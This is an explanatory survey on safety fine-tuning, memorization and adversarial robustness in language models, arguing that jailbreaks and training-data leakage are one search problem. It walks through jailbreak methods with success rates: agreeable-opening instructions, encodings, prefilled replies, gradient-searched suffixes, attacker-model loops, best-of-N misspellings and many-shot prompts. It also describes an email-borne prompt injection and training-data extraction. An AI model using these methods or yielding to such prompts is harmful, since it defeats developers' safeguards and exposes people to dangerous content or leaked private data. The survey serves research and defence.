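# Safety alignment and training-data leakage in large language models as problems of adversarial robustness

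## What are safety fine-tuning, memorization and adversarial robustness?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, then trains it on far less data to behave as an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. A model that has had safety fine-tuning is called aligned, whatever deeper goals it may have. Memorization is a side effect of training in which the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, encode some specific texts so closely that the model gives them an unusually high probability. Adversarial robustness is how well a property of a model holds when someone chooses the inputs, or changes the model, in order to break it. The property might be that the model refuses to help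 with a crime, or that it never outputs a private record from its training data.

### Tokens and the probability of a text

Language models handle text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a token that marks the end.

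If the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt always produces the same text. Most systems instead pick each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick.

The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication. For a three-token continuation of some context c:

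P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂)

Suppose the context is "The library opens at" and the continuation is "nine every morning", with one token per word. If the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.20, "every" 0.10 after "nine", and "morning" 0.50 after "nine every", the whole continuation has a probability of 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%. This product shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that fifty tokens at 90% each come to about 0.5%, and a hundred tokens to about 0.003%. It is therefore unusual for a model to give a long, exact passage a probability of even a few per cent.

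### What each stage of training changes

A language model is first pretrained to predict each next token in its training documents. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, since both follow questions on the web. The objective also does not reward politeness or caution, and base models reproduce the toxicity and profanity of their sources.

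*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as its weights. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then added 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, so the models could handle longer texts. These stages took about 47 of 56 days for the larger model, and all the later stages took the remaining nine. The team also included some instructions and worked reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of skills data to prepare the model for the later stages, so the line between a base model and an assistant is less clear than the definitions suggest.

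The next stage is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and continues training on them with the same next-token objective. After this training, the model is much more likely to follow a question with an answer than with another question. Safety fine-tuning also begins at this stage. The developer adds prompts that ask for harmful things, paired with suitable responses, and trains on them in the same way. In the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's ordinary chat model, about 110,000 of the 2.15 million prompts (5%) came from three collections of safety prompts.

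Demonstrations give a model examples to imitate, but they don't show which of two plausible responses is better. Preference training adds that information. The version that became standard comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors and first fine-tuned the company's base model, GPT-3, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

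The effect on behaviour was large but uneven. The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks that should be answered only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues note that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

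Developers have since simplified the procedure and taken people out of much of it. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The judge can also be another language model that has already been through preference training, as *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, points out. For many of their pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, without using a judge. About a tenth of the prompts at this stage came from safety datasets.

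Many current models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule-based checker. A program can check a sum or run code, so this stage mostly builds skill. Its effect on safety seems to vary. The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 89.5 on its developers' safety evaluation after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 at the end. The larger one scored 92.1, 88.9 and 89.5 at the same stages. A related model that writes out its reasoning before answering started much lower, at 65.8, and rose to 70.7. In the two chat models, at least, most of the measured safety was present after supervised fine-tuning, the first and simplest stage of post-training.

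### Refusals, and the filters around a model

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates safety refusals from knowledge refusals, which a model gives when it has no reliable answer, as with an obscure question. The researchers trained three families of models to give both kinds. Models that learned knowledge refusals first kept their general abilities, whereas safety training followed by knowledge training could make a model hold back in general. Only safety refusals matter for jailbreaks, but the two kinds can look alike, so a careless test will count them together.

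Training a model to refuse harmful requests can leave it refusing too often or too rarely. A model may refuse a historian's question about a massacre because the question resembles harmful prompts in its training data. At the other extreme, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a freely downloadable chat model, complied with about 70% of a set of plainly harmful requests. An "instruction-tuned" model has therefore not necessarily had strong safety fine-tuning, and an attack that succeeds against a model like this one has overcome little resistance.

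A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other. Safety fine-tuning makes "I can't help with that" more probable after certain prompts, but no separate rule inside the model forbids other responses. If a model refuses a request with a probability of 99%, a user who sends it a hundred times, with an independent random draw each time, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one response that is not a refusal. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trains three base models in three different ways and compares their "refusal circuits", the connected components inside each network that produce the refusal.

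A developer can also put protections around the model. Barolo describes ChatGPT as an application built around a model, with a fixed set of instructions and safety filters that block harmful replies. Such a filter is usually a separate program that reads the user's message or the draft reply and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A filter can also protect training data by checking each reply against a list of texts that must not appear. An experiment on a commercial chat service tests the model and its filters together, while an experiment on downloaded weights usually tests the model alone, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

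### Memorization

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to its training documents. From most of them, the model learns grammar, facts and style without retaining the wording, but it also retains the wording of some, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in the training data of Meta's LLaMA 1 models. They gave the models the beginning of the passage and computed the probability of the exact continuation. For the version with 30 billion weights, it was about 35%, so a person who repeatedly supplied the beginning would get Fitzgerald's exact words roughly once in every three attempts. For a fifty-token continuation, a probability of 35% requires an average of about 98% per token, which ordinary prose does not reach. Getting the text out in this way is called extraction,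 and it is evidence that the weights encode the text. Litigants now frequently cite this research, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes, so the question of what counts as valid evidence has become a practical one. Most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had not memorized most of the 200 books in their sample.

### Adversarial robustness

The study of adversarial robustness in neural networks took its present shape with image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing. In symbols, with x for the picture, f for the classifier and l for the wrong label, they looked for

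the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still within the permitted range. The exact problem is hard, so they settled for an approximate solution, and for every network and every picture they tried they found one. In one demonstration the network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although to a human eye they looked the same as the originals.

Their experiments with handwritten digits show why this differs from ordinary error. One small network classified all its training images correctly and misclassified only 1.64% of new ones. Deliberately chosen pixel changes averaging 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5%. Testing on typical inputs, however extensive, would not have revealed the network's vulnerability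 to chosen changes.

The altered images also misled networks they were not made for, including networks trained on different data, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. An attacker could therefore sometimes prepare an attack on one network and use it on another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels, each chosen to shift the output in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. They also found that training on such examples reduced a network's errors. The problem has persisted despite these early explanations and remedies, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to understand it mathematically.

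Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, extended the question to aligned language models. An attack on an image is interesting only if the picture still looks unaltered, whereas a person trying to get forbidden text out of a chatbot has no one to deceive and can type whatever works, including gibberish. Text also comes in discrete tokens, which makes the search harder than adjusting pixel values. The attacker is looking for a jailbreak, an input that makes an aligned model produce what its safety fine-tuning was meant to prevent, rather than an input that produces a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are worth studying because real attackers may use them and because, even where no attacker exists, they show how badly a system can behave in the worst case.

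### What an attacker can reach

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and change, and what resources the attacker has. Threat models for language models differ most in the kind of access the attacker has. The table describes typical kinds of access. Hosted services mix them. For example, a service that offers fine-tuning may not show probabilities.

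| Access | What the attacker can do | What remains in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send messages and read the replies | Safety fine-tuning, the provider's filters, the fixed chat format |
| Programming interface with probabilities | Also read how likely the model finds particular tokens, and so tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt | Largely the same, though the format may be looser |
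| Fine-tuning service | Also train a copy of the model on chosen examples | The provider's checks on the training examples and on the finished model |
| Full weights | Inspect and change anything, compute exact probabilities, run the model without filters | Whatever protection the weights themselves still contain |

The chat format hinders attackers more than it may seem to. A chat application places hidden markers in the text to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the user controls only the words between them. Someone with the weights can leave the markers out or write the opening of the assistant's reply. An attacker can also now fine-tune a model with far less computing power than its developer has, using methods that train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged.

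Meta and Google have released model weights without the training data, and projects such as Olmo that release both are rare. Without that data, leakage can be hard to confirm, because a reply that looks like a private letter may be copied from the data or invented by the model. The training data is hardly needed to judge a jailbreak, since anyone can read the reply and decide whether it is harmful.

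Leakage here means that a model reveals training data, which it reproduces from its weights. A chatbot can also reveal text in its current context, such as the developer's hidden instructions, a document the user has uploaded or an earlier part of the conversation. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, an outsider plants instructions in an email, and an assistant that processes the inbox follows them and sends the user's messages elsewhere. Those messages were in the model's input and need not have been in its training data, so the remedies are mostly restrictions on what the assistant can read and where it can send data.

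## Why are jailbreaks and training-data leakage studied as one problem?

Someone who wants a chatbot to explain a crime and someone who wants it to repeat a private email from its training data face the same search. Each needs an input that makes an output likely although the developer meant to prevent it. One formula covers both:

find the x in X that maximizes Pr[S(x, y) = 1], where y is the model's reply to x.

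X is the set of inputs that the threat model permits. S is the success condition, which equals 1 when the attack has worked and 0 otherwise. Only S differs between the two problems:

- For a jailbreak, S(x, y) = 1 if a judge calls y harmful.
- For leakage, S(x, y) = 1 if y contains a passage of training text, of some stated minimum length, that x did not supply.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) use a version of the jailbreak condition in which the judge is a program that looks for toxic words. For a model that samples its replies at random, they suggest requiring the probability of success to exceed some threshold ε. They mention emitting private training data as another goal an attacker might have, and say they chose toxic language mainly because a program can check for it. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, kept largely the same search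 method while changing the objective, and found inputs that made a chat model swear, reveal its hidden instructions or generate text without stopping. The hidden instructions were in the model's context, so revealing them was not training-data leakage in the sense used here, but a search for inputs that leak training data would look the same.

The words "that x did not supply" matter because a model can copy from its prompt. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, therefore subtract any text that a matching passage shares with the prompt before measuring the passage's length. Jailbreak research needs a similar rule. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that a user who types harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has not discovered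 anything. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) includes the rule in its definition of memorization, which depends on the length of the shortest prompt that elicits a text exactly. If that prompt is much shorter than the text, most of the text must have come from the model.

### Ordinary use and attack

Testing a model on typical conversations measures how often it misbehaves on average. But an attacker chooses the input, so robustness depends on the highest probability of failure over all permitted inputs, which is hard to infer from that average. In a harmless example, Geiping and colleagues chose a sequence of random numbers that a LLaMA-2 chat model had a 0% chance of producing in reply to a normal message. They then searched for a 256-token input that would elicit the sequence, and with that input the model produced it every time.

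A failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust either, if the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues ran two published search methods against Vicuna, a chat model whose developers had fine-tuned it to avoid toxic replies. The methods could change up to 30 tokens, and they succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time. To check whether the methods were too weak to find working inputs, the researchers built tests with known answers. They used brute force on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to find inputs that led to a rare output, then checked whether the search methods could find any input with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of these tests and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that no working input existed.

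Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. Searching for an adversarial input is far easier with pixels than with tokens, and altered images produced the chosen toxic output in every case. They conjectured that a better text search would do the same to text-only models. Soon afterwards, a team that included Carlini published such a search, which confirmed the conjecture. Geiping and colleagues used that search for most of their attacks.

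The same argument applies to leakage. In the usual test, researchers give a model the beginning of a training text, take the most likely token at every step and check whether the result matches the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss a memorized text. One model in the study reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage and then went wrong because it ranked the correct next token second, so the usual test would count the passage as safe. But when the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, which means a user would need about six attempts on average. Ordinary testing also made ChatGPT's leakage look slight until researchers found an attack that raised the rate about 150-fold, according to Ege Cakar's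 notes on an AI safety seminar at Harvard.

Developers can improve a model's average behavior without improving its worst case. Rando and colleagues think this has happened with jailbreaks, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones, but most still produce harmful text when someone attacks them well enough.

### How repeated attempts add up

Both kinds of attacker can also try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

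1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.01, as for the model that refuses 99% of the time, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for a hundred attempts. To reach a chance of at least p, an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.01 the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the attacker needs 299 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues use this formula to define a text as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. When they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the results agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to a newer kind of model that doesn't have to write text from left to right. For jailbreaks, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attacks on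 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts.

The formula applies to a single request or training text, and using an average q gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of a set of requests have q = 0.0199 and the other half have q = 0.0001. The average is 0.01, but after a hundred attempts the attacker has succeeded on about 44% of the requests, compared with 63% if every request had q = 0.01. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in real data, where a minority of very resistant requests lowers the average. They describe the curve as a power law, although *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the fit is clean.

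Attempts may also not be independent. If a model always picks the most likely token, a hundred attempts with the same prompt all produce the same reply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in their own experiment for *Depth, Not Breadth* and reran it with random sampling. Likewise, a separate filter with fixed verdicts will block a repeated message every time if it blocks it once. Other defences ask the model to judge the request as part of its reply, so with random sampling each attempt gets a new decision. On one model, Zhang and colleagues found that a defence of this kind stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but over a hundred attempts per request it let through 12 of 100 harmful requests at least once. A separate filter that stopped 95.6% of attempts let through 10. An attacker may do better than the formula suggests by learning from each reply, and will do worse if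 the provider suspends their account.

Repeating an attack also gives the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, there is a 63% chance that it will count at least one of a hundred harmless replies as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests without changing them appeared to succeed for 100% of the goals when the check only looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when a language model was the judge, and 42% when the researchers informally read the replies themselves.

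### Shared researchers and shared lectures

Many of the same people study both problems. Milad Nasr, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Katherine Lee worked on the 2023 paper about adversarial alignment and on the extraction study by Hayes and colleagues. Nicholas Carlini, Daphne Ippolito and Florian Tramèr also worked on the adversarial alignment paper, and on the study of copying by Aerni and colleagues.

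University teachers also cover the two subjects together. In a lecture at Northeastern University, Oprea (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, covered the extraction of training data from GPT-2 and then an automated attack on the refusals of aligned chatbots. In her slides, she gives the two attacks different objectives but describes the attacker's capabilities in identical words: the attacker can prompt the model and obtain its next-word predictions, but doesn't know its weights. In the Harvard session that Cakar describes, students read the 2023 paper on adversarial alignment and one on extracting training data, and Carlini lectured on both.

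The way researchers discovered the ChatGPT leak is better evidence that the two problems are connected than shared authors and timetables, which may only reflect the habits of a small field. According to Cakar's paraphrase, Carlini told the students that his team was trying to jailbreak a model into outputting harmful instructions when they noticed it producing what looked like random garbage. Investigating that output led them to the attack that extracts training data.

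### Where the two problems differ

Whether a reply is harmful depends on a policy and on how strictly the judge applies it. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attack got harmful replies to 67 of 100 requests by the standard criterion, but only 24 requests got replies with usable detail. Whether a reply leaks training data, however, is a question of fact that anyone with the data can check by searching it for the passage.

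Few outsiders have access to a model's training data. Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web text instead, which can reveal only part of the copying. A match may also be a stock phrase that the model would have produced anyway, so they compared the models with people writing on the same tasks. Rando and colleagues add that the web contains so many duplicates and near-duplicates that it can be unclear whether a particular document was in the training data. Even so, researchers can agree on what evidence would settle a claim of leakage, whereas they often can't agree on what would settle a claim of harm. A 20% jailbreak rate is therefore not comparable to a 20% extraction rate. This is a reason to report the two separately, but it hardly weakens the case for studying the attacks together. It may even strengthen that case, because extraction gives researchers a target on which they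 can verify that an attack succeeded.

A more serious difference is that leakage can happen with no attacker. Aerni and colleagues gave models from four companies 3,696 ordinary writing prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear word for word on the web. Much of this was probably harmless, since 50 characters is less than a line of print. Longer matches were rarer, with about 2.5% of replies containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Human writing generally overlapped less with the web, except for some plagiarized film reviews. The models also copied almost twice as much in news articles about events covered in their training data as in articles about later events, which suggests that memorization accounts for part of the overlap.

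The case for studying jailbreaks and leakage together is weaker when a model copies training data in ordinary conversations. The users want original text, and they may publish someone else's words without knowing it. A model can also give a harmful answer to an innocent question, but a jailbreak by definition involves an attacker. Attacks search for worst-case inputs, so a developer who runs only attacks will not learn how often ordinary copying occurs. A low average rate of copying does not rule out bad cases either. When Aerni and colleagues used prompts that encouraged originality, copying fell on average, but the models still occasionally reproduced very long passages.

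One argument for studying jailbreaks and leakage together is that a rare success can do harm in both cases, and an average can hide it. Leaking one correct phone number or medical record is enough to harm someone, however rarely the model reveals such things. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often check a number by other means, so a success after many attempts may be as useful as one on the first. One harmful answer from a jailbreak can also be enough, although someone usually has to act on it before anyone suffers, and the same advice may be available elsewhere. Rando and colleagues warn that rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable.

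The strongest reason against studying the two problems together is that only training-data leakage has a defence with a provable guarantee. That defence, differential privacy, mathematically limits how much any one training record can change the trained model. Rando and colleagues see little hope of a principled defence against jailbreaks as long as harm has no formal definition and the set of possible inputs has no useful bounds. They do not list a lack of principled defences among the difficulties of membership inference, the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

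Geiping and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability, even after preference training. On those assumptions, teaching a model to withhold a memorized record is no safer than teaching it to withhold dangerous advice. But the developer can also limit how much the model can learn from the record. This is much harder for dangerous advice, which the model may have pieced together from many ordinary documents. Someone who regards leakage as just another kind of jailbreak could easily overlook the option of limiting what the model learns and rely on refusals to protect private data.

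## How can a prompt get past safety training?

Safety fine-tuning makes a model likely to refuse the kinds of requests covered in that training, and a jailbreak is a prompt for which the training fails. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for why this happens, and researchers still use both.

One way is to exploit competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can add an instruction to a harmful request, telling the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal is then unlikely, because in most pretraining text people who agree warmly don't decline in the next sentence.

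A prompt can also exploit mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does. For example, a model may have learned from the web to read a computer encoding that makes a sentence look like random letters, but have seen examples of refusal only in ordinary language. It may then carry out an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

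### Evidence for the two explanations

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods of getting past safety training on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took or adapted 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. Asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. GPT-4 complied with 22% when the prompt asked for a reply that opened agreeably, but with only 6% when it asked for a neutral greeting instead. Another prompt, which banned the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25% of the requests and on none when its rules were reversed. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not only how unusual they were, although with 32 requests the gap between 22% and 6% is just five replies.

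Encoding both the request and the reply worked for 34% of requests on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. It worked for only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the encoding. This fits mismatched generalization, since the attack works only if the model is capable enough to understand the encoding. A prompt that combined several methods of both kinds succeeded on 94% of requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude, and about as often on 317 further requests that the researchers hadn't seen when designing the attacks.

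Later results support the competing-objectives explanation. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, refused every harmful request they made directly. When they wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, so that it seemed to have judged the request safe and begun to answer, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Wei and colleagues had predicted that making models larger would not solve this problem, because the usual training procedure rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour even while it learns to refuse.

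The evidence on mismatched generalization is more mixed. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article by Metz and Hsu (May 2026), supports it by describing how researchers in Italy used poetic language to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. Models are trained on a great deal of verse, and safety datasets probably contain little of it. But Wei and colleagues expected more capable models to be vulnerable in more ways, since they can interpret more kinds of input. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), reports something closer to the reverse in eight models with downloadable weights. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models, and lowered it on three of the five larger ones. The models differ in training as well as size, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but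 developers can evidently extend safety training along with capability.

Both explanations also remain partly conjecture. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they inferred the causes from the models' behaviour. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two as hypotheses, and tries to make them more precise by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is less similar to anything in its safety training.

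### Searching for a suffix with gradients

The early jailbreaks were the work of people typing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work with the text search that confirmed the conjecture of Carlini and colleagues. Their method leaves the user's request q unchanged and looks for a suffix s, a string of tokens to place after it. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

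L(s) = −log P(y* | q, s),

where y* is the beginning of a reply that agrees to the request. If the model gives y* a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and at 50% it is about 0.7.

Zou and colleagues choose a suffix that targets only the opening of the reply, because a request has many possible harmful answers and a suffix that forces one exact answer would be useless for other requests. Once a reply has begun by agreeing, the model tends to continue, as competing objectives would suggest. The target opening y* also restates the request, because a search for a single agreeable word might settle on a suffix that changes the subject.

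The hard part is choosing the tokens. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about a million ways to change one token, and an exact test of each would require running the model. Gradients narrow the choice. The software represents the token at position i as a list of zeros with a single 1, which marks the token in use. The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in that list grew slightly. Replacing token a with token b therefore changes the loss by roughly

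g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. The estimates are crude because a gradient describes small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore uses them only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the replacement with the lowest exact loss, and repeats.

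An older method, AutoPrompt, uses gradients in nearly the same way but chooses one position before looking for a replacement. When the goal was to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded for 3% of strings and the new search for 57%. Zou and colleagues also added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for one suffix that would work for all of them. On the same model, that suffix worked for 84% of 100 requests that were not used in the search.

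Computing a gradient requires the weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore optimized suffixes on open models, mainly Vicuna, and tried them on closed models with 388 new requests. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% of requests succeeded. No single short suffix worked on more than 47.4% of requests for GPT-3.5 or 34.5% for GPT-4.

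It is not fully clear why a suffix optimized on one model should work on another. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna resembles OpenAI's models because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which would explain why the suffixes transferred so much better to GPT-3.5 than to Claude 2. Searching on several models at once favours suffixes that exploit something the models share. But the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models was still decreasing slightly. This suggests that the search was by then fitting the suffix to quirks of the open models. In their 2026 benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that attacks optimized against one family of models do not always transfer to a wider range of models.

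### Using a language model to write the attack

An attacker who can only send messages to a model can use another language model to search for a prompt that works. In PAIR, a method from 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the reply and score to revise its prompt, and this repeats until the judge scores a reply as a success or the search reaches a preset limit. The suffix search optimizes for an agreeable opening as a proxy for a harmful reply, whereas PAIR optimizes for the judge's score directly, so it can also find prompts whose replies the judge wrongly scores as successes.

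Wei and colleagues had already automated part of an attack in this way. They asked GPT-4 which phrases in a request were sensitive, then disguised those phrases, which worked for 34% of requests on GPT-4 itself and 59% on Claude v1.3. Other methods give the attacker model a set of techniques to use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three small open models, including one in which a model rewrites each request using five persuasion techniques. This attack was the most successful of the eight according to one of the study's three judges, a language model that graded each reply. It succeeded on an average of 53% of requests by that measure, compared with 21% for PAIR.

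Since 2025, attackers have also been able to use reasoning models, which write out a plan before they act. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that off-the-shelf reasoning models can plan and carry out an entire attack without human help. They keep their plans in a scratchpad that the target can't see, start with educational or hypothetical questions, and gradually move toward harmful requests. If this holds generally, each improvement in reasoning also gives attackers a more capable tool, whether or not it makes the target safer.

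### Best-of-N sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) replaced intelligent search with random changes to a request's spelling and capitalization. Their program sends an altered request and tries again with new changes until it gets a harmful reply or reaches N attempts. They ran it on 159 requests and checked by hand every reply that their automatic judge flagged as harmful. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the program succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request worked on Claude 0.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request were enough to succeed on 50% of them, at a total cost of $9.

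The success rate R rose with N in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues describe with the power law

−log R = a N^(−b).

The rate on Claude was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so −log R fell from 0.89 to 0.25. That gives b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log R by about 1.9. The formula gives a rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts. A developer can use such a curve to estimate the danger from many attempts by testing only a few. Hughes and colleagues predicted the results at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although their forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

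Randomly altering a prompt works better than repeating it unchanged. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded on 68% of requests for Claude, about 3.5 times as many as the same requests repeated word for word. For GPT-4o the ratio was 22. But when a prompt that had worked was resent, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Some misspellings therefore raise the chance of a harmful reply without reliably producing one, and many attempts make at least one success likely.

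*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law and models these two sources of luck separately. It gives each altered prompt a fixed probability of success, e^(−α − η/T), where α depends on the request, η is a random barrier that differs between alterations, and T is the temperature. The failure rate then falls ever more steeply as attempts accumulate, so no single exponent describes the whole curve. When the success rate is close to 1, −log R is nearly equal to the failure rate, so the two descriptions conflict there. The model, fitted on up to 100 alterations, predicted results at 10,000. It also implies that sampling several replies to each altered prompt can be more efficient than sampling one, whereas Hughes and colleagues had found no benefit. However, most of the experiments added noise to the numbers inside small open language models, which a user of a chat service can't do.

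### Long prompts, conversations and changes of style

A long prompt can contain a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. Models learn in pretraining to continue patterns, and here continuing the pattern means complying. This is another case of competing objectives, but it uses examples instead of instructions. When Hughes and colleagues combined the method with random alterations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from 6,000 to 274. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested a version of the attack with far fewer examples and no repeated attempts, and found that it almost never worked on two of the three models.

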